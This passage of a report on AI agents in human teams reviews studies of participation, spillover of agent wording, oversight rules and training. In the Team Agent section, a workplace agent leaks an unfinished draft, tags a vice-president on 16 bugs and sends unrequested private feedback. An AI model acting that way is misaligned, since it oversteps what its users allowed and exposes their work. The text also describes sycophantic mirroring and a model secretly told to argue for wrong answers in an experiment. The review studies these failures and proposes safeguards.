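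In both experiments, the agents wrote a lot and repeated themselves. In the survival task, the agent's messages were nearly three times as long as the students', despite instructions to keep them short. Many students came to treat it as a secretary and asked it to read back the list. Students in groups with an agent used more social language than those in all-human groups. When one student celebrated the finished ranking with the slang word "fire", the agent took it literally and explained that nothing can burn on the moon without oxygen.

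Studies of how much people say have also had mixed results. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people spoke less often and more briefly in mixed teams than in all-human ones. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), people who did not know a teammate was an AI sent a median of 11 or 12 messages each, depending on the AI's persona, compared with 10 in all-human groups. That difference was not significant, and members participated about as evenly as in all-human groups.

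Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, avoided the problem of group size by adding an agent to groups that already had four or five people. The groups predicted baseball results, with four and a half minutes for each question, and alternated between working with and without the agent. The agent looked up facts online and offered them unprompted. It wrote 18% of the messages in its groups, and people sent 0.66 messages a minute whether it was there or not. This is good evidence that an agent can participate without reducing how much people write. The researchers did not measure whether people still responded to each other's ideas.

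Groups with the agent picked the winning team 76% of the time, compared with 60% for groups without it (p = 0.050). They did no better at predicting whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure (41% against 45%). Schumann and colleagues suggest that the agent helps only when people already know the subject, but their test for a difference between the two kinds of question was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The experiment also had no condition in which people read the same facts on a web page, so the facts may have helped more than the agent's presence in the conversation. Three of the four researchers work for the company that makes the agent.

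### Effects over several weeks

All the groups described so far had only just met their agent. In the mountain-rescue experiment, the researchers found no sign that the loss of responsiveness grew during the 18 minutes, and concluded that it began immediately. They could not tell whether it would fade over a month.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions with an agent called Alex Ivy. The software limited the agent to about 30% of the turns so that it would not crowd people out. In nine teams the agent challenged quick agreement. In the other eight it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out ideas that the others had overlooked.

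Students rated the inclusive agent less helpful than the challenging one in every session. They also rated their own teamwork, including whether members built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. On that scale, teams with the inclusive agent started below the other teams and finished above them, so a one-afternoon trial of both agents would have favored the challenging one on both measures.

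The crossover is interesting, but the evidence for it is limited. It rests on three survey questions and 17 teams, and the researchers loosened both agents' instructions after the first session. The new instructions might have improved one agent more than the other, which would look like a slow change in the teams. The researchers argue that this can't bias the comparison because they changed both agents at the same time, but that doesn't rule out unequal improvement. The study also had no all-human teams, so we don't know whether limiting the agent's turns prevented the loss of responsiveness.

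### Borrowed words and uneven results

An agent can affect a group even after it has left the conversation. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments that tested for this. In the first, people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either empathic or formal. Each participant then talked about the work face to face with another person. Because people who have done the same task share some vocabulary anyway, the researchers looked for words specific to the AI that the task would not explain. They found that the AI's wording carried over into the later conversation.

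In the second experiment, groups of three or four people solved a problem with a voice assistant. The researchers varied how helpful it was and how human it sounded. They report effects on the groups' shared language, the topics members attended to together, their shared mental models and their cohesion. They measured cohesion partly by how often people used pronouns, which is only an indirect sign of it.

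In the bus project, suppose the agent calls the blank arrival times "incomplete records" and Priya and Jonas pick up the phrase. The phrase assumes an error, which makes it harder for anyone to ask whether the buses ran at all. The formula for over-reliance would not detect this, because neither of them has accepted a wrong answer. Shared vocabulary also helps people in a group understand each other faster, so the remedy is to choose the words deliberately, for example by using "blank arrival time", which is about as short and assumes less.

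The effect of an agent can also differ a lot from group to group. Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues gave teams in Pisa 25 minutes to solve four puzzles and escape from a room (*Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, July 2026). Some teams had three people, and others had two people and an artificial agent, which was a plain computer box, an avatar on a screen or a lifelike robot. Some mixed teams did exceptionally well and others did much worse. The all-human teams were more consistent and more likely to solve all the puzzles, although they took longer and made more errors.

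A company with fifty teams might accept that spread if the average improved. The transport office has one report due on Friday, so the chance of being one of the bad teams matters more to it. The study was exploratory and its mixed teams were one person short, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a bad result is.

The studies disagree about whether people talk less or respond less to each other, but several suggest that people's opinion of an agent is a poor guide to how it affects their group. Riedl and colleagues found spillover even among people who reported little trust in the AI. In the control task, people's opinion of the AI improved over time but the team's performance did not. In the five-week study, students rated one agent less helpful than the other, but its teams ended up happier with their teamwork. A survey about the agent alone would miss these effects, so the office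 should also ask Priya, Jonas and Amina about one another.

### Acts nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, the agent could do little except talk. A workplace agent can also edit documents, invite people to meetings and pass on files. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes what happened when Google gave more than 20 of its teams such an agent, called Team Agent. Over five months, it produced more than 11,000 responses in over 41,000 conversational turns. Researchers who had not helped build it interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including both people who liked it and people who didn't.

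The interviewees described these acts that nobody had requested:

| What the agent did | How people took it |
|---|---|
| Suggested turning a long exchange in the chat into a meeting | Welcome |
| Suggested a meeting to people who were enjoying a debate | Unwelcome, because they had to decline a meeting that neither side wanted |
| Asked two people who were filling a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread | Welcome |
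| Found a bug by a route that one user thought no person would have tried | Welcome |
| Told someone privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan | Welcome |
| Marked differences between versions of a document as errors | Unwelcome, because the alerts cost many developers part of a morning |
| Posted a link to an unfinished poster from the team folder | Unwelcome, because its author was not ready to show it |
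| Tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs | Unwelcome, because the vice-president had no part in fixing them |
| Objected privately to the tone of a sarcastic joke | Unwelcome, and alarming to a colleague |

Suggesting a meeting helped in one case and was a nuisance in another. An agent can't tell a stuck argument from a productive one by the number of messages alone. In the other failures, agents also broke rules that nobody had written down, since people at work usually know them. For example, a colleague who can open a draft knows that having access doesn't entitle her to share it.

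People also reacted differently to feedback from an agent. One engineering lead told the agent in front of the team to stop talking, and it replied privately that it would prefer to get such feedback offline. The lead was impressed and shared the message. Other interviewees wanted no feedback from an agent at all, and one called giving feedback "a manager thing".

Small actions by the agent also caused trouble. When somebody asked for help in the chat and the agent reacted, colleagues assumed the request was being dealt with, and the person got no help. Requests can also go unanswered in teams without an agent. A student interviewed for *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that people in larger teams tend to feel that "someone will get to it". An agent that reacts to everything makes it easier to assume that someone will.

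Some interviewees felt watched. Several described moving sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to channels without the agent. One suspected that the team had begun to use its shared chat less, but the researchers did not check the message counts. If the team did use it less, both the agent and the people left out of the private channels would miss information.

We can't tell from the study how often any of this happens, because it relies on the memories of 17 people at a company that is unusually keen on AI. But one case is often enough to show that a rule is needed. The office should say what its own agent may do with drafts, however many posters Team Agent leaked.

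### When to interrupt

The timing of an unrequested suggestion affects whether people accept it. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), researchers at the software company JetBrains followed 15 professional developers for five days while their code editor offered unrequested suggestions for improving the code. Across 229 interventions, developers accepted suggestions more readily just after a commit, when they save a finished set of changes, than in the middle of a task.

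A developer who has just committed code is between pieces of work. Suggestions may also be better then, because an editor that makes them mid-task may flag something the developer was about to fix. It makes sense to hold suggestions until the commit unless the problem will get worse in the meantime.

People in a group seldom reach a break at the same time. When Priya has just finished cleaning a file, Jonas may be halfway through a sentence. The agent can hold a private message until the recipient reaches a break, but a message in the shared channel interrupts everyone at once. If each person takes five seconds to read it, the three of them lose 15 seconds in total. In a channel with 1,500 people, the total would be just over two hours.

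The baseball agent had a procedure for deciding when to speak:

1. It read each new stretch of the conversation and scored how badly the group needed a fact.
2. It weighed that score against how much conversation had passed since it last spoke.
3. If somebody had asked a question or seemed unsure of a specific fact, it could come in quickly. If a fact was merely interesting, it waited and collected more.
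4. It then wrote a short message and named its source.

In the survey afterwards, 82% of responses described its contributions as timely. The experiment did not include an agent without this procedure, so we don't know how much the timing rules contributed to that result. The procedure also works best for facts. To tell whether a debate needs a meeting, an agent would have to judge how the people feel about it, and Team Agent failed to do this.

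### Rules to agree on in advance

The Google researchers want teams to consent to an agent and to write a code of conduct for it. Interviewees who felt they had a say in how Team Agent joined their team were more patient with its mistakes. One who felt it had been "thrust upon us" resented nearly everything it did unprompted. So Priya, Jonas and Amina should agree on the rules before the agent joins the channel.

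The team working on the bus report should first decide when the agent may speak. It could post unprompted when it is about to remove data, when somebody quotes a figure that contradicts the records, or when a deadline is at risk. Everything else can go into one daily summary. The agent should react to a request for help only if it is taking the job on, and then it should say so.

A group that limits the agent's share of turns should also limit the length of messages. If the agent takes 30% of the turns but writes messages three times as long as everyone else's, as the agent in the survival task nearly did, it writes 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the words.

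The group also has to decide whose instructions the agent should follow. One user of Team Agent compared it to an intern with nine people "telling them what they should be doing". The office has already put Priya in charge of decisions about data and Jonas in charge of those about the text. If Jonas asks for a chart from records that Priya has told the agent not to use yet, the agent should tell both of them about the conflict instead of obeying whoever wrote last.

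Next, they should decide whom the agent may message. Team Agent could send private messages only to people on a list the team had set up, but one user complained that nobody on the team had agreed to the messages. Apparently, not everyone knew about the list. Asking each person takes a minute and avoids this problem.

The kind of request also matters. One participant in the allyship study was comfortable with AI for small things such as sending a document, but less so when it asked for other people's time or effort. Another said that if an AI prompted her to help a teammate, she would worry that the teammate did not feel able to ask her directly. The agent can send Amina the list of blank rows, but Priya herself should ask Amina to spend an afternoon on them.

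Deciding what the agent may pass on is harder. Team Agent's developers excluded private conversations from the memory it uses in group channels. This protected people's privacy, but some users found the agent less useful. They contrasted it with a good programme manager, who takes account of confidential information when planning without revealing it. Users also worried that, because the agent shares memory between channels, something said in a channel of 20 people could appear in one of 1,500.

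Under a cautious rule, the agent shares information only with people who could already see it, and shares anything it makes from several sources only with people who could see all of them. If a chart combines a file open to Priya and Amina with a file open to Priya and Jonas, the agent may show it only to Priya until somebody gives permission. Drafts should stay with their author, even in a shared folder. Team Agent's users could tag a message, document or bug #NoAgent to stop the agent from reading it, but that works only when people remember to use the tag.

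Under this rule, the agent could not tell Jonas about the sick drivers. It could ask Amina for permission to post "Please check with Amina before interpreting January." Even that sentence reveals that there is something to know, so she should approve the exact wording. If she refuses, the agent should keep the blank rows in the data, as it would if nobody had replied, and leave out the reason.

The group then needs a way to recognise and undo what the agent has done. Team Agent's users had no easy way to find and reverse all the changes from one of its runs, because the chat and document software was designed for people. The researchers recommend separate permissions for agents, visible marks on their actions and a clean way to undo them. In the office, the agent could work under its own account and save each night's edits as one batch, which Priya could reverse in one step.

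The agent should ask before it shares a file, tags somebody outside the group or sends an invitation, because these acts can't be reversed. Deleting the link doesn't help once Jonas has seen a draft, and the vice-president had already received the 16 notifications. It also helps to limit repeated acts. If the agent had to stop for approval after three comments on a document, a misunderstanding about versions would leave the team with three comments to deal with, and they wouldn't lose a morning.

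Finally, they should agree on how the agent will gain more freedom. Several of Google's interviewees compared the agent to a new employee, who gets easy tasks first and more independence after doing them well. Team Agent had wide freedom from the start, and one user said it "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". The researchers propose giving it powers gradually. In the bus project, the agent might begin by answering only when somebody asks. It could then send its unprompted suggestions to Priya, who decides which ones to post. Later, it could post them itself.

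"After it has done well for a while" is too vague a condition for moving up. If Priya approves 20 suggestions in a row, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that the share is below 5%, she would need to approve 59 in a row. Twenty is probably enough for harmless messages, but not for invitations to the head of the office.

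The team should decide how much freedom to give the agent separately for each kind of act, based on its record with that kind. One interviewee found Team Agent very good at debugging and hopeless at social norms, a combination rare in people. Fifty good corrections to a table are therefore no reason to let the agent settle an argument between Priya and Amina. If the supplier replaces the model, the team should start a new record.

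## Training people to work with agents

Rules limit what the agent may do, but somebody still has to notice when its message about "incomplete records" is wrong. Priya, Jonas and Amina could learn four different things that would help:

- **The task:** what a blank arrival time can mean, and how to calculate a delay.
- **The agent:** what it does well and how it tends to fail.
- **Teamwork with an agent:** how to brief it, monitor it, correct it and take over from it.
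- **Their own reliance:** how often they accept wrong work or reject right work, and on what kinds of item.

Amina probably knows more than anyone about why buses in her depot get cancelled, but nothing about the other three areas. A typical course wouldn't help her much. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) say in Fortune that most company training has covered basics such as prompting. Prompting is only one part of briefing.

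Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee that someone will work well with AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. The model raised average performance, but some people gained much more than others. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would gain more, but skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying the model's output did. Anand randomised access to the model but not this skill, so skilled people may have done better for other reasons. Participants were also studying a subject on their own, so the findings may not apply to someone like Priya, who has worked with the bus records for years.

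### Getting to know the agent

People can learn about an agent by reading about it or by working with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a reconnaissance game with 60 people. Each person flew one aircraft while a program flew another. The program followed fixed rules and did not use a language model. In four-minute rounds, they had to find out which targets were hostile and then identify those targets' weapons, which meant flying into range and risking damage. The program's aircraft was harder to damage than the person's. The person could let the program set its own priorities, set them for it, or steer it from point to point.

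One group read six pages about the program's decision-making, strengths and weaknesses. The document imitated a model card, which developers publish to describe a machine-learning model. A second group flew a practice round with the program, and a control group learned only the commands and that the program would help with the search. The researchers recorded scores, control methods and who did which job. They paused the game to ask about the aircraft's positions and damage. Afterwards they measured workload and trust, interviewed everyone, and gave a short quiz on what the program would do next.

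| Group | What people tended to do | Average score | Quiz (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Gave the program the dangerous work and steered it closely | 1,287 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | Gave the program the dangerous work but more often let it set its own priorities | 1,295 | 1.84 |
| Control | Used the program more to search for targets, then moved towards the other groups' strategy | 1,275 | 1.50 |

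People who knew the program found a sensible division of labour sooner, but the differences in scores and quiz results were not statistically significant.

The documentation group's caution explains part of this. Someone who left all the dangerous work to the program typically scored about 1,300, with 600 points for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. To score much more, the person had to finish early, which meant taking some risk because the program could not identify every weapon in time by itself. Many people in the documentation group stuck to the safe plan. Those who had practised were more willing to experiment, but reported more effort and frustration.

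In the interviews, people said it helped to know how the program made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than they were. Most found the formulas behind its priorities too complex to use during play. Eight people in the documentation group needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Among people who had read the document or practised, those with a background in AI tended to score lower on the quiz, averaging 1.45 compared with 2.11 for the others, though the trend was weak. Bowers and colleagues suspect that these people expected the program to behave like other programs they knew. The researchers recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation, though they did not test the combination.

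Six pages can cover most of what a rule-based program will do, but nobody can write down the rules of a language-model agent, so its card should report test results instead. Half a page would be enough for the bus project: "The agent merged the depots' files correctly in 30 of 30 tests and found 12 of 20 planted gaps. It tends to treat blanks as errors, and it cannot contact the depots. These tests were run on 3 November and need repeating if the model changes."

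### Briefing, monitoring and taking over

According to the National Academies review, training improves the performance of human teams. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), a study in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, examines whether efficient training in human-agent teamwork skills can also improve collaboration. In other trials, people learned one skill at a time, mostly with chat assistants that answer questions rather than carry out long tasks.

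Of the ways to train people to work with agents, briefing has the most evidence. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports a randomised study of 164 law students taking an exam. Some had optional access to a language model, and others had the same access plus about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher (p = 0.027). Access without training did not help. Because more of the trained students used the model, the higher scores don't show that training made each student better at using it.

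In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with a language-model assistant. People with worse rankings got worse advice, apparently because the model mirrored what they told it. Teaching people about this tendency reduced the mirroring more than general training in prompting did, but errors still carried over.

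Priya should still note her own view before consulting the agent, as suggested earlier, but she should write it where the agent can't read it. She should then ask, "What could a blank arrival time mean?" If she writes, "These blanks look like errors, don't they?", the agent may just repeat her guess.

Monitoring an agent includes approving its actions as well as reading its output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% also regularly approved some kinds of action with little scrutiny. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since letting an agent read a file usually does little harm. But someone who checks every line of a data-cleaning script may still click "allow" when the agent asks to overwrite the original records, so training should cover which actions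 need careful checking before approval.

A team can find out what else to practise by asking its members to draw how they supervise their agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) used this method with 19 experienced developers, after observing them work on their own code with their usual agents. If Priya's drawing goes straight from "agent cleans file" to "Jonas gets chart", it leaves out checking the cleaned file, so she can practise that step.

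Guidance during early practice seems to help people make use of an AI partner. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports two pilot studies of a design task in which people could add and remove stations by hand or with an AI's help. People who had early guidance on using the AI teamed up with it more robustly than people who learned at their own pace, but their designs were no better. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a logistics task, again found more robust teaming, along with a tendency towards higher scores. Part of the benefit in the pilots was that people used the AI regularly in the test sessions. Regular use is helpful if people would otherwise forget the AI is there, but it can also mean over-reliance.

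The trials with language models taught people to ask and to check, but did not teach them to stop an agent halfway through a job and take over. People need to practice this with a half-finished file, because they have to work out what the agent has already changed.

### Practising with an artificial partner

A team can't always practise together, so software might stand in for the missing people. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a restaurant game. A waiter knows what the customers like and recommends dishes, while a chef knows which ingredients are left and cooks. Neither can see the other's information.

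Fourteen people first gained experience as chefs by playing ten games each, and the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort their play into three styles. New waiters then practised for 75 minutes with a human chef, a program that imitated the human chefs' choices, or a scripted program that followed the waiter's recommendations where it could. A fourth group only read the instructions. None of the partners used a language model, and the waiters did not know whether their chef was human. Finally, every waiter played with two human chefs they had not met, one whose style they had practised with and one whose style was different.

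During practice, waiters with human chefs scored highest, averaging 0.13 more on a scale from 0 to 1 than those with the scripted program and 0.42 more than those with the imitating one. But in the test with new chefs, the groups did not differ significantly, and waiters who had not practised did about as well. A good practice score may therefore reflect a good partner more than what the trainee has learned.

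The experiment doesn't show that practice is useless. Although 52 people took part, the reported statistics imply that the final comparison covered only 33 waiters, or about eight per group. Chang and colleagues added the group without practice later, so they did not assign people to it at random alongside the others. Waiters could watch replays of the chef's moves during practice but not during the test. Random differences between customers also made the scores noisy.

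The experiment's design is more useful than its result. It tests trainees with both familiar and unfamiliar styles of partner, so researchers can tell whether they have learned something about teamwork or only how to work with the familiar style. Sorting partners by style makes the experiment more practical, because the researchers need to cover three styles instead of fourteen individual chefs. Chang and colleagues would now add checks that people have finished learning before the test, and scenarios in which the players need each other. The office could adapt the design for Priya by testing her on new files from the agent she practised with, and then on files from a different model.

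### Learning to judge one's own reliance

People who have taken a long course on AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who got the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per case.

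All the doctors had taken the course, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same problem, because all 60 doctors in the trial had training.

Training can also make people more suspicious without making them much better at telling good work from bad. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils attended a short workshop on using a language model for science problems. Compared with a control group, they then accepted fewer vague prompts, asked more follow-up questions, and took more account of the prompt's precision when judging the model's answers. But they were only slightly better at telling vague prompts from adequate ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

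Questionnaires are unlikely to reveal whether people would accept an agent's wrong answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model going through its training, and afterwards rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs (55.2 against 51.4). An employer can't tell from those ratings which wrong answers the participants would accept.

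Giving people feedback on their actual decisions looks like a promising way to train them to work with agents. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that had hidden instructions about which answer to argue for. When people were given the right answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

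In the first of the four experiments, with 123 students and GPT-4.5, students learned how far to trust the adviser in general but not how to recognise its bad answers. The unhelpful model's success rate in changing students' answers fell from 56% to 35% over four conversations with feedback. But on the fifth question, which students had felt unsure about, the same model persuaded 61% of them. Across all the groups, students accepted false answers on that question about as often as true ones (82% and 76%).

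Students became easier to mislead after a run of good answers from a model. After four conversations in which it was always right, they accepted 96% of the false answers it argued for on the last question. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar danger in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. No group saw errors from the start, so the study can't show how much of the drop was caused by the first ten suggestions. Still, trainers who begin with an hour of successes to build confidence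 may make people more likely to accept later errors.

People also need help to see when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limits, then a case in which they ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that it had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion afterwards but did not test whether it helps.

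### A training session for one team

A colleague who will not take part should prepare the session from an earlier year's records and plant the errors. The first five parts take a little over two hours, and the last part follows a week later.

| Part | What people do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, 20 minutes | Read the agent's card, then try the agent on a spare file | Bowers and colleagues found faster adoption of sensible strategies but no higher scores, with a rule-based program |
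| First test, 25 minutes | Judge 30 items alone, without feedback | A baseline for comparison |
| Practice, 40 minutes | Judge 30 more items, with feedback after each | Jones and colleagues found that feedback changed reliance on language models, in students answering short questions |
| Takeover drill, 30 minutes | Brief the agent, stop it, repair the file and restart it | Only indirect, from guided practice in using an AI partner |
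| Discussion, 15 minutes | Compare the errors they missed and what would have exposed them | Hayden and colleagues recommend it but did not test it |
| Second test, 35 minutes | Judge 30 new items from the same agent and 15 from another model, without feedback | The idea comes from Chang and colleagues, whose own training had no clear effect |

Each item is a piece of the agent's work with a short message, such as "Removed 14 duplicate journeys from the Eastgate file." People first write down what they think, with "unknown" as an option. They then accept the work, reject it or refer it to a depot.

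Ten of the 30 practice items in each set are wrong. Some leave out cancelled buses, some count journeys twice after a merge, and some describe a chart in a way that contradicts its figures. At least two of the wrong items should be among the first five, so that nobody starts with a long run of good answers.

The feedback should explain how to spot the error. Jonas already knows that the agent makes mistakes, so "Wrong" on its own would teach him nothing new. An explanation such as "Wrong: these journeys have different vehicle numbers, so they are not duplicates" would give him something to check next time. He needs the same detail when he rejects correct work. No trial described here compared the two kinds of feedback, but the example of the students who learned only how far to trust their adviser is a reason to try the fuller kind.

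In the drill, Amina briefs the agent on a new depot's file. Partway through, the agent starts a step, planned by the colleague, that would delete the cancelled buses. She has to stop it, find out which rows are already gone, restore them, finish a small part by hand and restart the agent with a better instruction. Then Priya and Jonas each take a turn with other files.

The tests should count both kinds of mistake, using the earlier formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance. A simple way to combine them is to subtract the share of right items a person rejects from the share of wrong items they reject. Suppose Priya and Jonas start with the same results:

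| | Wrong items rejected | Right items rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, first test | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 25 points |
| Priya, second test | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 60 points |
| Jonas, second test | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 points |

Priya has become better at telling right work from wrong. Jonas catches twice as many errors as before, but mostly because he rejects more of everything. On real files, where far fewer than a third of the items are wrong, he would spend most of his time redoing good work. He could practise more on the signs of each error, or refer doubtful items to Priya.

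Ten errors per test are too few to judge one person with confidence. If someone always has a 50% chance of catching each error, their scores on the two tests will differ by four or more about 12% of the time. The office should repeat the test, or combine several people's results, before it changes anyone's duties. Including a few items without the agent's answer would also show whether people can still do the work themselves.

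The colleague should tell everyone afterwards how often the agent is wrong on ordinary files, because a session full of planted errors may leave them too suspicious of it. People can then keep practising during ordinary work. Anthropic's course on working with agents advises teams to define what counts as a pass for each task and to review the week's work together. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* similarly recommends reviews after the work and practice in deciding when to override AI. Both recommendations are advice rather than trial results.

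The 15 items from another model show how far the training carries over. If Priya does well on both sets, she has probably learned to check agents' work on bus records in general. If she does well only on the first set, she has learned this agent's habits, and the office should repeat the session when the supplier replaces the model.

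## Training agents to work with people

Practice can teach Priya how her agent tends to fail, but the agent's developers can also train it to suit the people it will work with. One method is self-play, in which an AI system practises with copies of itself and keeps whatever raises the score. It has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. It is much less effective at training partners for people, because the copies can settle on habits that nobody else shares.

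Researchers have studied this problem mostly in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup for a shared score. The early programs learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with points as the reward) and contained no language model.

### Why self-play fails with a person

Suppose two cooks share a narrow kitchen that forms a ring around a counter. If both walk in the same direction, whether clockwise or anticlockwise, they deliver ten soups. If they walk in opposite directions, they block each other and deliver none.

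| Soups delivered | Partner walks clockwise | Partner walks anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Program walks clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Program walks anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

The two conventions are equally good, so chance decides whether a training run settles on clockwise or anticlockwise. A program that has learned one convention delivers ten soups with a copy of itself, so its developers see a perfect score, but it delivers none with a program that has learned the other. With a person who picks each direction half the time, it averages five.

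A better partner would wait to see which way the person goes and then follow. If waiting reduces the number of soups delivered from ten to nine, this partner delivers nine with anyone. Self-play removes the habit of waiting, because a program whose copy always walks clockwise delivers more soups by setting off at once.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports much the same thing with real people. In the study's ring-shaped kitchen, self-play programs usually kept moving in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the programs used only one of the two pots and waited for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the other.

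This weakness is hard to see in competitive games, because an opponent who plays badly only makes winning easier. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a program plans for 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent slips. In a similar example where the players share a score, the program plans for 8 points and gets 1, because its partner doesn't make the move the plan needed.

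Copies of an agent that trained together could develop conventions that people misread. In a shared spreadsheet, for example, they might leave a cell blank to mean "checked", while a human teammate reads the blank as "nobody has looked at this".

### Learning from recorded human play

The first remedy that Carroll and colleagues tried was to give the program a more human partner during training:

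1. They recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games for each of five kitchens.
2. From half of the recordings, they trained a model to predict what a person would do next in each situation. This is called behaviour cloning.
3. They made this model the new program's partner and rewarded the program for their joint score. The program learned a best response, meaning the way of playing that scores most with that particular partner.
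4. They used the other half of the recordings to train a second human model for testing.

The program's learned behavior depends on the human model. If the model walks clockwise 95% of the time, the best response in the ring kitchen is to walk clockwise too, which averages 9.5 soups against 9 for waiting. If the model walks clockwise only 60% of the time, waiting is better, averaging 9 soups against 6 for walking clockwise.

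Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one kind of program. The program with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play programs. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-play program in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in tests with the second human model. The researchers suspect that real people worked out how to handle a stubborn partner, which that model could not do.

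### Training with varied partners

Recording people is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it with a two-stage method called fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 programs separately by self-play, each from a different random start, so that the programs could arrive at different conventions. They saved each program before it had learned anything, halfway to its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. In the second stage, they trained a new program with partners drawn at random from this collection.

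The partners no longer learn during the second stage, so the new program has to adjust to them. If half of them walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, a program that always walks one way averages five soups, while one that waits and follows its partner gets nine. Training therefore now rewards waiting and following, a habit that self-play removed.

In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of programs. Fictitious co-play scored higher than self-play and the program with a human model, and participants preferred it to the others. Removing the half-trained and untrained partners from training cut deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human partner, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. Increasing the number of starting programs from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but using 128 raised them only to 10.8.

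Fictitious co-play still depends on the score matching what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case where the two differed. A person wanted to cook tomato soup, but the program added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless. Training with varied partners does little to prevent this if none of them tries to make tomato soup.

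Training programs from different random starts is also an unreliable way to get variety, since many of them may learn the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) deliberately trained an agent with partners that followed different conventions. When 25 people played in a ring-shaped kitchen, this was the only method of four to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

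### Coordination benchmarks in 2026

These programs learned one kitchen at a time. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They also trained their program to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's move. They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher with them than fictitious co-play and most of the other rival methods, even though those had trained in the two test kitchens. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

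The program also acted differently with strong and weak partners. It put its onion in the nearest pot and left the rest to the partner when the partner was well trained, but with a beginner it tended to walk to the pot that needed one more onion, so that at least one soup got started.

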